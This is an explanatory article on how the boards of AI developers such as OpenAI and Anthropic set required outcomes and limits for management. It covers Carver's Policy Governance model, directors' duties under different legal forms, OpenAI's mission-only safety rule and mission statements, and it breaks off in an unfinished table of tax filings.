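# How the Boards of AI Developers Set Objectives and Limits for Management

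## What the board of an AI developer decides

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells or gives away access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX also have other businesses. Each company has a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company, appoints the chief executive and oversees management. Most directors of large companies have other work and meet only several times a year. They cannot choose the training data or read every test result, so they delegate nearly everything to management.

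The board of an AI developer can tell management which results to achieve and which methods to avoid, and leave the remaining choices to the chief executive. A required outcome is a result that the board demands without saying how to reach it. A limit is a method or situation that the board forbids, whatever it would achieve.

### From owners to staff

In an ordinary business corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger, but they do not run the company and cannot give the chief executive orders. The board has that authority, but only as a group, so a single director has no authority to instruct an engineer. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires and directs the staff. The staff answer to the chief executive, the chief executive to the board, and the directors to the stockholders. The directors also have legal duties of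 their own. Votes are normally proportional to shares, though some companies issue shares with extra votes, which can let a founder with a minority of the stock choose the whole board.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors often choose their own successors. When a nonprofit controls a company, its board sits above the company's board. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, which builds and sells OpenAI's models, and those directors oversee the chief executive. Anthropic instead has a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

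The law requires boards to make some decisions themselves. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors must approve a merger before the stockholders vote on it. They must also approve any change to the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state, before it goes to a stockholder vote. Directors also declare dividends and authorize new shares. By custom, boards also choose, pay and dismiss the chief executive, approve the yearly budget and the largest purchases, and supervise the outside audit.

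Nothing on that list is specific to AI. Management decides whether to release a new model and which safety tests to run first, unless the board or a rule binding the board provides otherwise. Who makes these decisions therefore depends a good deal on what the board has written down.

### Carver's model

John Carver, an American governance consultant, thought the customary list was a poor guide to a board's job. In the paper *Le modèle Policy Governance et les organismes sans but lucratif* (2001), he and Miriam Carver point out that when directors approve a budget, nobody knows whether they have ordered the chief executive to follow every line or only the total, so the approval gives the board no standard by which to judge the chief executive later.

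Carver's alternative, Policy Governance, replaces approvals with written policies. Some cover how the board conducts itself and delegates, and the board's chair interprets those. The policies that bind the chief executive fall into two categories, Ends, which set required outcomes, and Executive Limitations, which set limits.

Carver defines an End as a result, the people who are to receive it, and what it is worth, either in money or in priority over other results. Everything else is a means, even if the organization's survival depends on it. His example is a mental health center whose mission is to be a responsible employer that provides good services at reasonable cost. That mission contains no End, because the center could fulfill it without any patient getting better. He would have the board state instead that patients with major mental illness are to lead productive lives, in a community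 that accepts them, for about what other providers spend to get the same result.

Carver also says that the board writes on behalf of the organization's owners. For a community hospital, the owners are the community, in a moral sense if not a legal one. For a business, they are the stockholders, so Carver (2000), in *A Theory of Corporate Governance*, expects a company's Ends to be short statements about shareholder value, such as a long-term return above the market's. A factory is a means, and by the same reasoning so are an AI model and its testing. This approach fits Alphabet more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have a public purpose as well as investors. Their boards would have to name the result they want in the wider world and weigh it against the return.

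If the Ends are met, the means must have worked, so Carver sees no reason for a board to question their effectiveness. But the board uses Executive Limitations to forbid means that are imprudent or unethical, which are unacceptable even when they work.

The board writes each policy by starting with the broadest value and narrowing it. It might first forbid the chief executive to allow "fiscal jeopardy." If the directors would find any reasonable interpretation of that phrase unacceptable, they add a narrower prohibition, such as one against letting the ratio of current assets to current debts fall below 1.7 to 1. The broad prohibition stays in force because the ratio alone would not rule out other ways of going broke. The directors keep narrowing the policy until they can accept any reasonable interpretation of it, and leave the rest to the chief executive's discretion.

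A board makes a strong commitment when it agrees to accept "any reasonable interpretation" of its policies. The official principles are set out in *Policy Governance Principles and Model Consistency Framework* (2025), published by GOVERN for IMPACT, the association that promotes the model. They require a reasonable interpretation to include measures and standards that the chief executive can defend, and the full board judges whether it does. A reasonable interpretation stands even if it is not at all what the directors had in mind. They may rewrite the policy for the future, but they may not mark the chief executive down for failing to guess what they meant.

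The board therefore reviews performance only by comparing what happened with what it wrote. In Carver's example, the chief executive may not spend more than the year's receipts except through acceptable debt, and that debt may not exceed either $200,000 or the amount the organization can repay within 60 days from uncommitted revenue. The May report shows spending of $3,694,800 against receipts of $3,654,728. A 45-day loan of $60,000 covers the $40,072 shortfall, and a guaranteed grant of $75,000 will repay the loan. A director can quickly see that both limits were met. The board may also get evidence from an auditor or its own inspection instead of from the chief executive.

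### One college's policies

Oakland Community College, a public two-year college in Michigan, adopted a set of such policies in October 2025. Its *Ends* (2025) begins with a single statement that students and residents can advance their economic mobility and personal growth and contribute to the region, to a degree that justifies continued investment by taxpayers and individuals. This statement contains all three of Carver's elements. Narrower statements follow, including one that graduates looking for work hold credentials for jobs that pay enough to support a family. The chief executive decides how to achieve these results, including which courses to offer, which teachers to hire and which employers to approach.

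Some of the narrower statements are less clearly Ends. One is that employers have access to workforce training and consulting. Access to a service does not yet change anyone's life, so a strict reader of Carver would call it a means.

The trustees also set limits. *Financial Conditions & Activities* (2025) first forbids fiscal jeopardy and spending that does not serve the Ends, then forbids particular things, such as using a restricted fund for purposes other than its own. *Communication and Support to the Board* (2025) forbids the chief executive to leave the board uninformed. The chief executive may not let the board remain unaware of an actual or expected breach of any End or limit, whatever the reporting schedule, or keep quiet on noticing that the board is breaking its own rules.

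The same policy also forbids the chief executive to "neglect to submit timely monitoring data," which amounts to an order to submit it. GOVERN for IMPACT warns against this phrasing, giving "shall not fail to" as an example of a prescription written as a limit. The phrasing does little harm in a rule about reports, which the board needs anyway, but a board that used it to choose the college's software would have gone back to managing.

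### Why a prohibition leaves more room

In Carver's scheme, the board approves in advance any means it has not forbidden. If there are twenty ways to reach a required outcome and the board forbids one, the chief executive can switch among the other nineteen without asking permission. Prescribing one way would rule out all the others, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

Nobbie (2001), in *Testing the Implementation, Board Performance and Organizational Effectiveness*, a doctoral dissertation on Policy Governance, uses two circles to contrast the model with traditional governance. A traditional executive may act freely only within a small area and needs the board's approval for everything else, while an executive under Policy Governance may do anything outside a small forbidden area.

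Carver's most important reason for directors not to choose methods is that if a method they chose fails, the chief executive can fairly blame them. A board that sets only results and prohibitions can still hold the chief executive to both. He adds that staff usually know more about methods than part-time directors do, which is surely true when the work is training an AI model.

Governing by prohibition depends on the board knowing what to forbid. A school board member who answered Nobbie's survey complained that the chief executive "has taken advantage of us not thinking of every limitation" and had made major decisions without telling the board. Carver answers that a board that starts with the broadest prohibition leaves nothing out, because anything imprudent or unethical is already forbidden. But if a ban on imprudence is the only limit that applies to a decision, the chief executive may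 use any reasonable interpretation of "imprudent," and in a new field with few settled standards of prudence, many interpretations will pass as reasonable.

### Does it work?

The evidence for Policy Governance is limited. Nobbie compared 32 nonprofits in the United States and Canada that used the model with 309 nonprofits from a random sample and 26 that had worked with the National Center for Nonprofit Boards, which taught a different approach. The Policy Governance group did better than the random sample on two measures: improvement over five years in meeting the organization's goals, and the chief executive's job satisfaction. She found no significant difference between those two groups in the ratio of revenue to spending, the ability to obtain resources or the quality of internal processes. The Policy Governance group did not do significantly better on any measure than the group that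 had worked with the National Center.

The study cannot establish that training improves boards or that the choice of model matters less, although that is a natural reading of its results. Twenty-six organizations are too few to rule out a moderate difference, most of the measures were chief executives' own opinions, and the boards had volunteered. Nobbie notes that members who had spent time and money on the model had reason to speak well of it. Among the 32, those that followed the model more closely also reported smoother internal processes and more satisfied chief executives, but that could as easily be because well-run organizations find a demanding system easier to keep up.

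The model's supporters concede most of this. Fryday-Field, Wiener and colleagues (2021) write in *The Use, Implementation, and Impact of the Policy Governance System* that research on boards is sparse and that no conclusive evidence links what boards do to how organizations perform. Their study was for the same association that publishes the official principles. They interviewed people at 13 organizations that used the model, to prepare for a proper test. They insist that any such test must measure how fully a board has adopted the model. That requirement is reasonable, but it also lets defenders dismiss any bad result by saying that the board had not really adopted the model. Nobbie reports that critics had already expected Carver to argue this.

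Critics also object to the distance between board and staff. The blog post *Correcting Carver* (2016) compares Carver to Plato, whose ideal state needed philosopher-kings, and argues that a board assumes too much of the chief executive when it treats the staff's work as immaterial to its own. It proposes regular, structured contact between directors and employees. Other critics, cited by Fryday-Field and colleagues, hold that a strict line between board and management weakens oversight. The counterargument is that directors who join in management neglect the work only they can do and may expose themselves to personal liability.

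Carver denies that his model leaves boards uninformed. Under it, directors may have any information they want, should spend perhaps half their time educating themselves, and can order an inspection, but a board has to choose to do these things. Ordinarily, the board receives a report in which the chief executive interprets the policy, argues that the interpretation is reasonable and supplies the evidence of compliance. A board that relies on that report alone will learn of a problem only if the chief executive recognizes it and is willing to report it.

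Size may be a further obstacle. A consultant who taught the model told researchers that in health care organizations with budgets above $300 million, quality and finance came before the board so regularly that it was hard to discuss them purely in Carver's terms. Boards can also stop following the model over time. *Where policy is good governance*, a 2008 assessment by In Trust, an organization that advises the boards of theological schools, describes boards that flourished under the model until the members trained in it left. Their successors still used the model's name but no longer practiced it. Other boards talked fluently about ends and means but could not produce a written policy when asked.

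### Reading AI developers through the model

No AI developer is known to have adopted Policy Governance, but the model is still useful for reading their documents. A director can ask whether a sentence in a charter or safety policy requires a result, forbids a method or prescribes one, and who has the right to interpret it.

Carver rejects board committees with authority over any part of the staff's work. OpenAI departs from this rule, because the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. In Carver's terms, the directors have taken back a decision about means, and they share the blame if it goes wrong. There is still a good argument for the committee's power, because under Carver's system the board corrects a chief executive after comparing results with policy. That works better for a budget overrun than for a release the company cannot undo.

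Of the six developers, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The other four are ordinary corporations. Where no committee is responsible for AI safety, the full board remains responsible for it.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Board committee that handles AI safety |
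|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority | No dedicated committee publicly known |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the votes | Audit and Compliance Committee, within general risk oversight |
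| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders at large; none holds a majority | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, within general risk oversight |
| SpaceX | Ordinary corporation | Founder Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | No dedicated committee publicly known |

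## Whom the directors must serve: shareholders, the mission and the public

Carver would have a board write its required outcomes on behalf of the organization's owners, but whom directors must legally serve depends on the organization's legal form. Suppose a board wants to hold back a profitable model because it might harm people who will never be customers. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give that reason openly, while those of an ordinary corporation have to explain how the stockholders will gain.

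Directors of ordinary corporations, PBCs and nonprofits all owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for whatever the organization exists to serve, not for themselves.

### The ordinary corporation

Delaware courts interpret the duty of loyalty that directors of an ordinary business corporation owe as a duty to increase the company's long-run value for its stockholders. Directors may pay staff well, give to charity or spend heavily on safety testing, as long as they expect stockholders to benefit eventually. They may not knowingly break the law, even if doing so would be very profitable.

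The best-known modern case is *eBay v. Newmark*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided in 2010. Craigslist, the classified-ads website, charged for very few of its ads, and its controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. After eBay, which owned about 28% of the stock, launched a competing site, the two men used their control of the board to adopt a "poison pill" that made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares or to sell its whole stake to one buyer. They told the court that they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service from eBay after their own deaths. Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the plan. He admired their wish to serve communities, but found that they had not seriously tried to show that the culture made the stockholders any money. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the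 company's value for its stockholders.

The same court took a similar view in 2024, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed a suit against Meta's directors. James McRitchie, a stockholder who also owned shares in many other companies, argued that the directors should have considered the damage Meta's products did to the wider economy, and so to the other investments of stockholders like him. Laster held that directors' duty is to increase the value of their own company. Harm that an ordinary corporation's AI model does to outsiders therefore counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, fines, new regulation or lost customers.

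The business judgment rule gives directors more room in practice than these cases suggest. A Delaware court presumes that directors making a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues must prove otherwise, for example by showing that a majority of the board had a personal stake or that the directors were grossly careless about the facts. If the stockholder fails, the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because judges examine takeover defenses more strictly than everyday decisions, and even then Chandler never ordered craigslist to charge for more ads.

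Directors have less discretion when a company is being sold. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. This slightly overstates the law, because Delaware courts have let boards refuse a high bid when they believed the company was worth more under its own plan. But Twitter's board could not have used that defense if it had refused only because it distrusted Musk.

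Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, Microsoft in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas. Corporate law differs in its details among these states, but in all three, directors answer to stockholders and judges defer to honest business decisions.

### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for companies that want a purpose besides profit. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit that its certificate of incorporation must name. Anthropic's public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI Group's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable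 work, benefits all of humanity.

The statute does not assign weights to the three interests. A board may let stockholders' returns decide nearly every close question, or let public safety do so, and treat either approach as balancing them. It would breach its duty if it failed to consider any one of them.

Section 365 also protects the directors. The balancing duty gives people affected by the company's conduct no rights against the directors, though ordinary tort law still applies to the company. The directors meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve," a test that few decisions would fail.

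Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the competing interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so normally nobody can collect damages from that director. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. A director whose shares would lose value if the company delayed a release can therefore usually vote on the delay and keep this protection.

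### The charitable nonprofit

The directors of a charitable nonprofit owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. It also held that judges should not second-guess these directors' honest decisions any more than they would those of business directors. A charity's directors have wide discretion over how to serve its purpose, but they cannot replace it with another.

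A charity can own a business and care about the business's revenue, as long as the money is for the charity's purpose and not for insiders or investors. The attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity."

The OpenAI Foundation's duty to protect its assets can conflict with its duty to promote safety. In October 2025 it held about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the original restructuring plan, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant could bias the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee toward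 speed. The Foundation would lose money from delays, as other investors would, even though it can spend its gains only on charity.

### The mission-only rule

As a PBC, OpenAI Group would ordinarily balance the three interests in every decision, but the restructuring agreements of October 2025 make an exception for safety. The company's directors must "consider only" the mission on "safety and security issues," according to the Delaware Department of Justice. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

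The rule binds the directors of OpenAI Group. Stockholders may still vote in their own financial interest, and the rule does not mention employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, so the rule binds him when he acts as one, but it does not mention the decisions he makes as an executive, such as setting a launch date. To govern those decisions, the board has to turn the rule into a limit on management.

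"Consider only" is stricter than "put first." A director who put the mission first could still use profit to choose between two equally safe options, which the rule forbids.

The excluded interests include the Foundation's own, since it is also a stockholder. They also include the value of employees' shares and the commercial plans of Microsoft, a large investor. The words "any other interest" also exclude the separate interests of people affected by the company's conduct, which section 365 would otherwise require the directors to weigh. Those people still count as part of humanity, which the mission is meant to benefit.

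The rule's weak point is the breadth of the mission. Directors may weigh the good that a model would do for its users, because that is a benefit to humanity. A director might also argue that a delay would reduce OpenAI's revenue, which pays for research that serves the mission. The rule clearly bars directors from considering revenue as a gain to stockholders, but it does not clearly bar them from considering it as a means to the mission. The OpenAI Charter, whose principles OpenAI Group must use in carrying out the mission, gives this argument some support because one of those principles is technical leadership. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A director therefore cannot assume that whatever keeps OpenAI ahead serves the mission.

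OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue in general, but the agreements partly define the term. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the fuller wording, the rule covers all actions and decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role, and the OpenAI Group board's decisions on the same matters. The committee can therefore bring a question under the rule by taking it up. The committee's own powers are less clear. They must match its practice before the restructuring, which a September 2024 document apparently describes, but OpenAI had not published that document when Not For Private Gain wrote.

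The rule plainly covers a decision to release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. It is less clear whether it covers cutting the safety team's budget, launching a companion chatbot for teenagers, or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly extending to lobbying. If the committee has not acted, the directors must first decide whether an issue concerns safety. They may have commercial reasons to decide that it does not, and the rule does not clearly forbid them to consider money when making that decision. A careful board would decide in writing which of the difficult categories count as safety issues before it has a particular product to sell.

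### Directors with two jobs

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as an observer. The agreements required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on OpenAI Group's board within a year, by late October 2026.

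A director who sits on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group has different duties on each. The Foundation's directors must serve the mission in every decision. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters, but on everything else they must balance it against stockholders' returns and other people's interests. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that serving on two boards does not dilute a director's duty to either company.

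The two roles mostly call for the same decisions on safety, which may be the rule's greatest practical value. They can conflict on other business. Suppose OpenAI Group could offer cheap access to its models in poor countries, at a steady loss. Its directors could lawfully refuse because of the cost to stockholders. As directors of the Foundation, the same people ought to ask whether that refusal serves humanity and, if it does not, whether to press for a change or replace themselves on OpenAI Group's board.

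The agreements require these directors to attend annual training on their duties. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could keep the roles apart consistently, and adds that if the shared directors become loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's control over appointments will be nearly meaningless. Its doubt is reasonable because the same person must fulfill both sets of duties, a problem that directors with no seat at OpenAI Group do not have. Minutes that record which board is acting, and on what grounds, would at least let an outsider check whether directors are keeping the roles apart.

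### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has no rule that its directors consider only the mission, so they balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and the public in safety decisions, as in all others. Those shareholders now include public investors as well as private ones. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

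Anthropic discloses its balancing duty on the cover of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, so buyers have notice that the board may lawfully choose a less profitable course. The cover also states that buyers will have little power to object, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the trust's special stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

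Anthropic warns that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," as quoted in Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that its efforts to reduce them may fail. Hiltzik is sarcastic about this, but companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly so that disappointed investors cannot later complain that they were not told. Warning stockholders that safety may cost money makes such complaints harder, but it does not commit the directors to spending money on safety.

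In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if it were the only developer to do so, but would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. If he is right, investors should expect short delays for testing more than a long pause that rivals do not share. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that the trust would mainly deal with long-range issues and extreme events.

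### A one-month delay

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in quarterly revenue, or about $3.3 billion a month, and a new model that is assumed to increase revenue by 15%. The safety staff want to delay its release by a month to fix a weakness that could help criminals attack computer networks. The delay would cost about $0.5 billion in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers costs money, but the example treats the two as equal.

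The directors also need to estimate the benefit of a month's delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious attack would cost the company $50 billion in damages and lost business, and cost the public a further $450 billion that the company would never have to pay. If the delay lowers the chance of such an attack by half a percentage point, the expected saving is 0.005 × $50 billion = $0.25 billion for the company and 0.005 × $450 billion = $2.25 billion for the public.

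| Directors' duty | What they may weigh | What they must ignore | Result on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The $0.5 billion loss and the company's $0.25 billion saving | The public's $2.25 billion, unless it will affect the company's value | Release, because delay costs stockholders a net $0.25 billion |
| PBC under the balancing duty | Both company figures, the public's saving and the stated public benefit | The directors' private interests | Either choice is probably lawful |
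| Charitable nonprofit running the business itself | Harm and benefit to the people it serves, and revenue as money for its purpose | Private profit for insiders or investors | Delay looks better, unless waiting costs beneficiaries more |
| PBC under the mission-only rule | Harm and benefit to humanity from releasing or waiting | The $0.5 billion and $0.25 billion as gains or losses to stockholders, including the Foundation | Delay, unless a month without the model costs humanity more than $2.25 billion |

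A small change in the estimated risk would change the result for the ordinary corporation. If its directors believed that the month would lower the risk by one full percentage point, the company's expected saving would rise to $0.5 billion and the delay would break even. Nobody can measure such a probability to within half a point, and a judge would not try to. Directors who honestly wrote that the delay protected the company's reputation would almost certainly win, but they would be in trouble if they wrote that it would never pay for itself and was the right thing to do for humanity. PBC directors could write that in the minutes, provided they had also considered the cost to stockholders.

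The PBC result is troubling in another way. On these figures, an immediate release would gain the stockholders a net $0.25 billion and expose the public to an expected loss nine times as large, yet it would be hard to show that no sensible person could have approved it. Only the mission-only rule excludes the stockholders' gain, and even under that rule the directors must consider what users would lose by waiting.

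Whether the mission-only rule applies also depends on the reason for the delay. If OpenAI wanted the month to repair its billing system, the rule would not apply, and OpenAI Group's directors would weigh the $0.5 billion as they would in an ordinary business decision.

### Permission or obligation?

Section 365 requires a PBC's directors to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders, but almost any balance will satisfy this requirement. Critics are therefore mostly right in practice when they say that the PBC form allows directors to protect the public but does not oblige them to. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the form gives its board "legal latitude" without making directors directly accountable to the general public. It said that this was not enough, and created the trust partly for that reason.

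Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), in which Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel studied more than 100 sales of public companies to private equity buyers. The sales took place under state laws that let directors consider employees, customers and communities, so the directors already had the permission that PBC defenders value. They obtained gains for stockholders, executives and themselves, but negotiated very little protection for anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita had argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that discretion alone would not help other groups, because directors' pay and careers give them reasons to favor stockholders.

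The study applies to Anthropic only in part, because the companies in it had ordinary boards and certificates that named no public purpose. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, and its lawyers set up the trust as one that exists to achieve a purpose, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Directors chosen by such trustees have different incentives from directors about to sell a company. Kevin Frazier and Tallarita discuss whether the difference is large enough in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast episode on what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

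Defenders answer that a board that already wants to be careful needs protection more than orders. Gadinis's Twitter example supports them, since in an ordinary corporation even unanimous directors may have to accept a buyer they distrust. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014) that benefit corporation laws could change managers' accountability, not merely encourage them to be good. He also recognized that stockholders keep the enforceable rights, which means that much depends on having investors who support the purpose. If the law required directors to put safety first, a judge enforcing that duty would have to decide how much testing is enough for a new kind of model, and directors afraid of lawsuits might delay useful products for little gain in safety.

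This permission therefore helps a board that wants to pursue the public benefit, but it is nearly useless for making an unwilling board do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. No listed PBC of this size has yet faced that test. Those already on the market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

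A board's legal duty can have little effect if the directors lack support and the staff are ready to quit, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board that dismissed Altman belonged to a nonprofit and had no duty to maximize investors' returns. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). He was back within five days. The board's stated reason for the dismissal was a lack of candor, so the episode was not a clean test of safety against profit.

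Other scholars worry that a mission can have too much power over investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examine companies that let mission guardians override investors, in a paper named after the risk they see in Ben & Jerry's. According to Fortune (2026), there are only three such companies, of which one failed spectacularly, one had already melted down once, and the third, Anthropic, was then preparing to go public. Fried also argues that OpenAI's restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Three companies are too few to establish how often such arrangements fail, but investors who expect failure may demand weaker guardians at the next company.

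Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Anthropic has already created a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee makes particular directors responsible for asking about safety, but it does not change the duty they must follow when deciding what to do. Anthropic's committee members must still balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, while OpenAI Group's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

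## Stating the outcomes the board requires

Once directors know whom they serve, they still have to tell the chief executive what result to achieve. Carver's Ends specify a benefit, the people who receive it, and its cost or priority. The board of an AI developer should also state in advance what evidence would show failure. Otherwise it will have trouble recognizing failure, because a popular model helps someone every day and management can always report a benefit.

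"Our models help people do better work" does badly on this test. It doesn't specify who the people are, how much their work should improve or what the company should give up to improve it, so one satisfied customer would make it true.

### What the developers have written

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The benefit could be income, health, knowledge or anything else, and "all of humanity" is also ambiguous. If AGI doubled most people's incomes but left a tenth of humanity permanently worse off, a director who takes "all" literally would call that a failure, while one who thinks of humanity as a whole might call it a success.

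The OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all," and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. This supports the literal reading, but it doesn't specify how much benefit management must produce, by when, or at what cost.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation now names humanity's long-term benefit, but the 2021 version named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," according to Willison (2026), a programmer who looked through copies of the company's certificates. The older wording at least listed kinds of improvement. The newer wording requires directors to count distant effects, which gives them some guidance on priority. It also makes failure harder to show, because one bad decade would not disprove a long-term benefit.

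Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their charters don't have to state a public purpose. The closest equivalents are statements of their aims, which management can rewrite. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Microsoft has used its present mission since 2015. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone "personal superintelligence," meaning AI that surpasses people and works for the individual user.

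| Developer | Stated aim | Benefit | Recipients | Cost or priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Open | Everyone | None in the mission itself |
| Anthropic | Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Open | Humanity, including future people | Weight on the long term |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Open | Humanity | None |
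| Microsoft | Empower every person and organization to achieve more | Ability to achieve more | Every person and organization | None |
| Meta | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Possession of a product | Everyone | None |

None of the five identifies evidence that would show failure. Microsoft's comes closest to naming a benefit, since it concerns what people can do. Meta's covers only delivery of the product, which may not improve anyone's life.

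A mission statement has to be short and lasting, so it shouldn't be expected to include a measure and a date. The board can set those in narrower policies under it. Tech Policy Press published an argument for going further and defining "safe" and "benefit all of humanity" in OpenAI Group's certificate, where the definitions would be public and durable. Their durability is also the drawback, because a definition of safe AI written in 2025 might already need revision.

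### Building AGI or ensuring that it benefits people

Building AGI is a means of benefiting people. A company could build it and still leave most people worse off, or people could benefit from AGI that somebody else built. Under its Charter, OpenAI intends to try to build AGI itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome." A rival's success therefore counts only if OpenAI's work helped bring it about.

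Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent to the attorneys general in April 2025, states that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. In a later update, Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that the company still sometimes describes its mission that way. Whether a board requires a working AGI or benefit to people affects how it judges its chief executive. A six-month delay for safety work is a setback if the goal is a working AGI, but it may be a very good decision if the goal is that people benefit.

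OpenAI has a reasonable argument for building advanced AI itself, which is that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The Charter's principle of technical leadership rests on this view. Building is therefore the favored means, but the board should still be willing to abandon it if another route would serve people better.

Anthropic's purpose is different because it includes developing and maintaining AI. If Anthropic stopped training new models and carefully ran the old ones, it could argue that it was still maintaining advanced AI. That argument would be much harder to make if it closed and handed its research to a competitor. The lawyers who designed its trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic has elsewhere described its mission as ensuring that the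 world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Another company could in principle achieve that, but Anthropic's certificate does not use those words.

### OpenAI's tax filings

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that asks them to describe their mission briefly. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) points out that the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, and compares OpenAI's answers for every year from 2016 to 2024.

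| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
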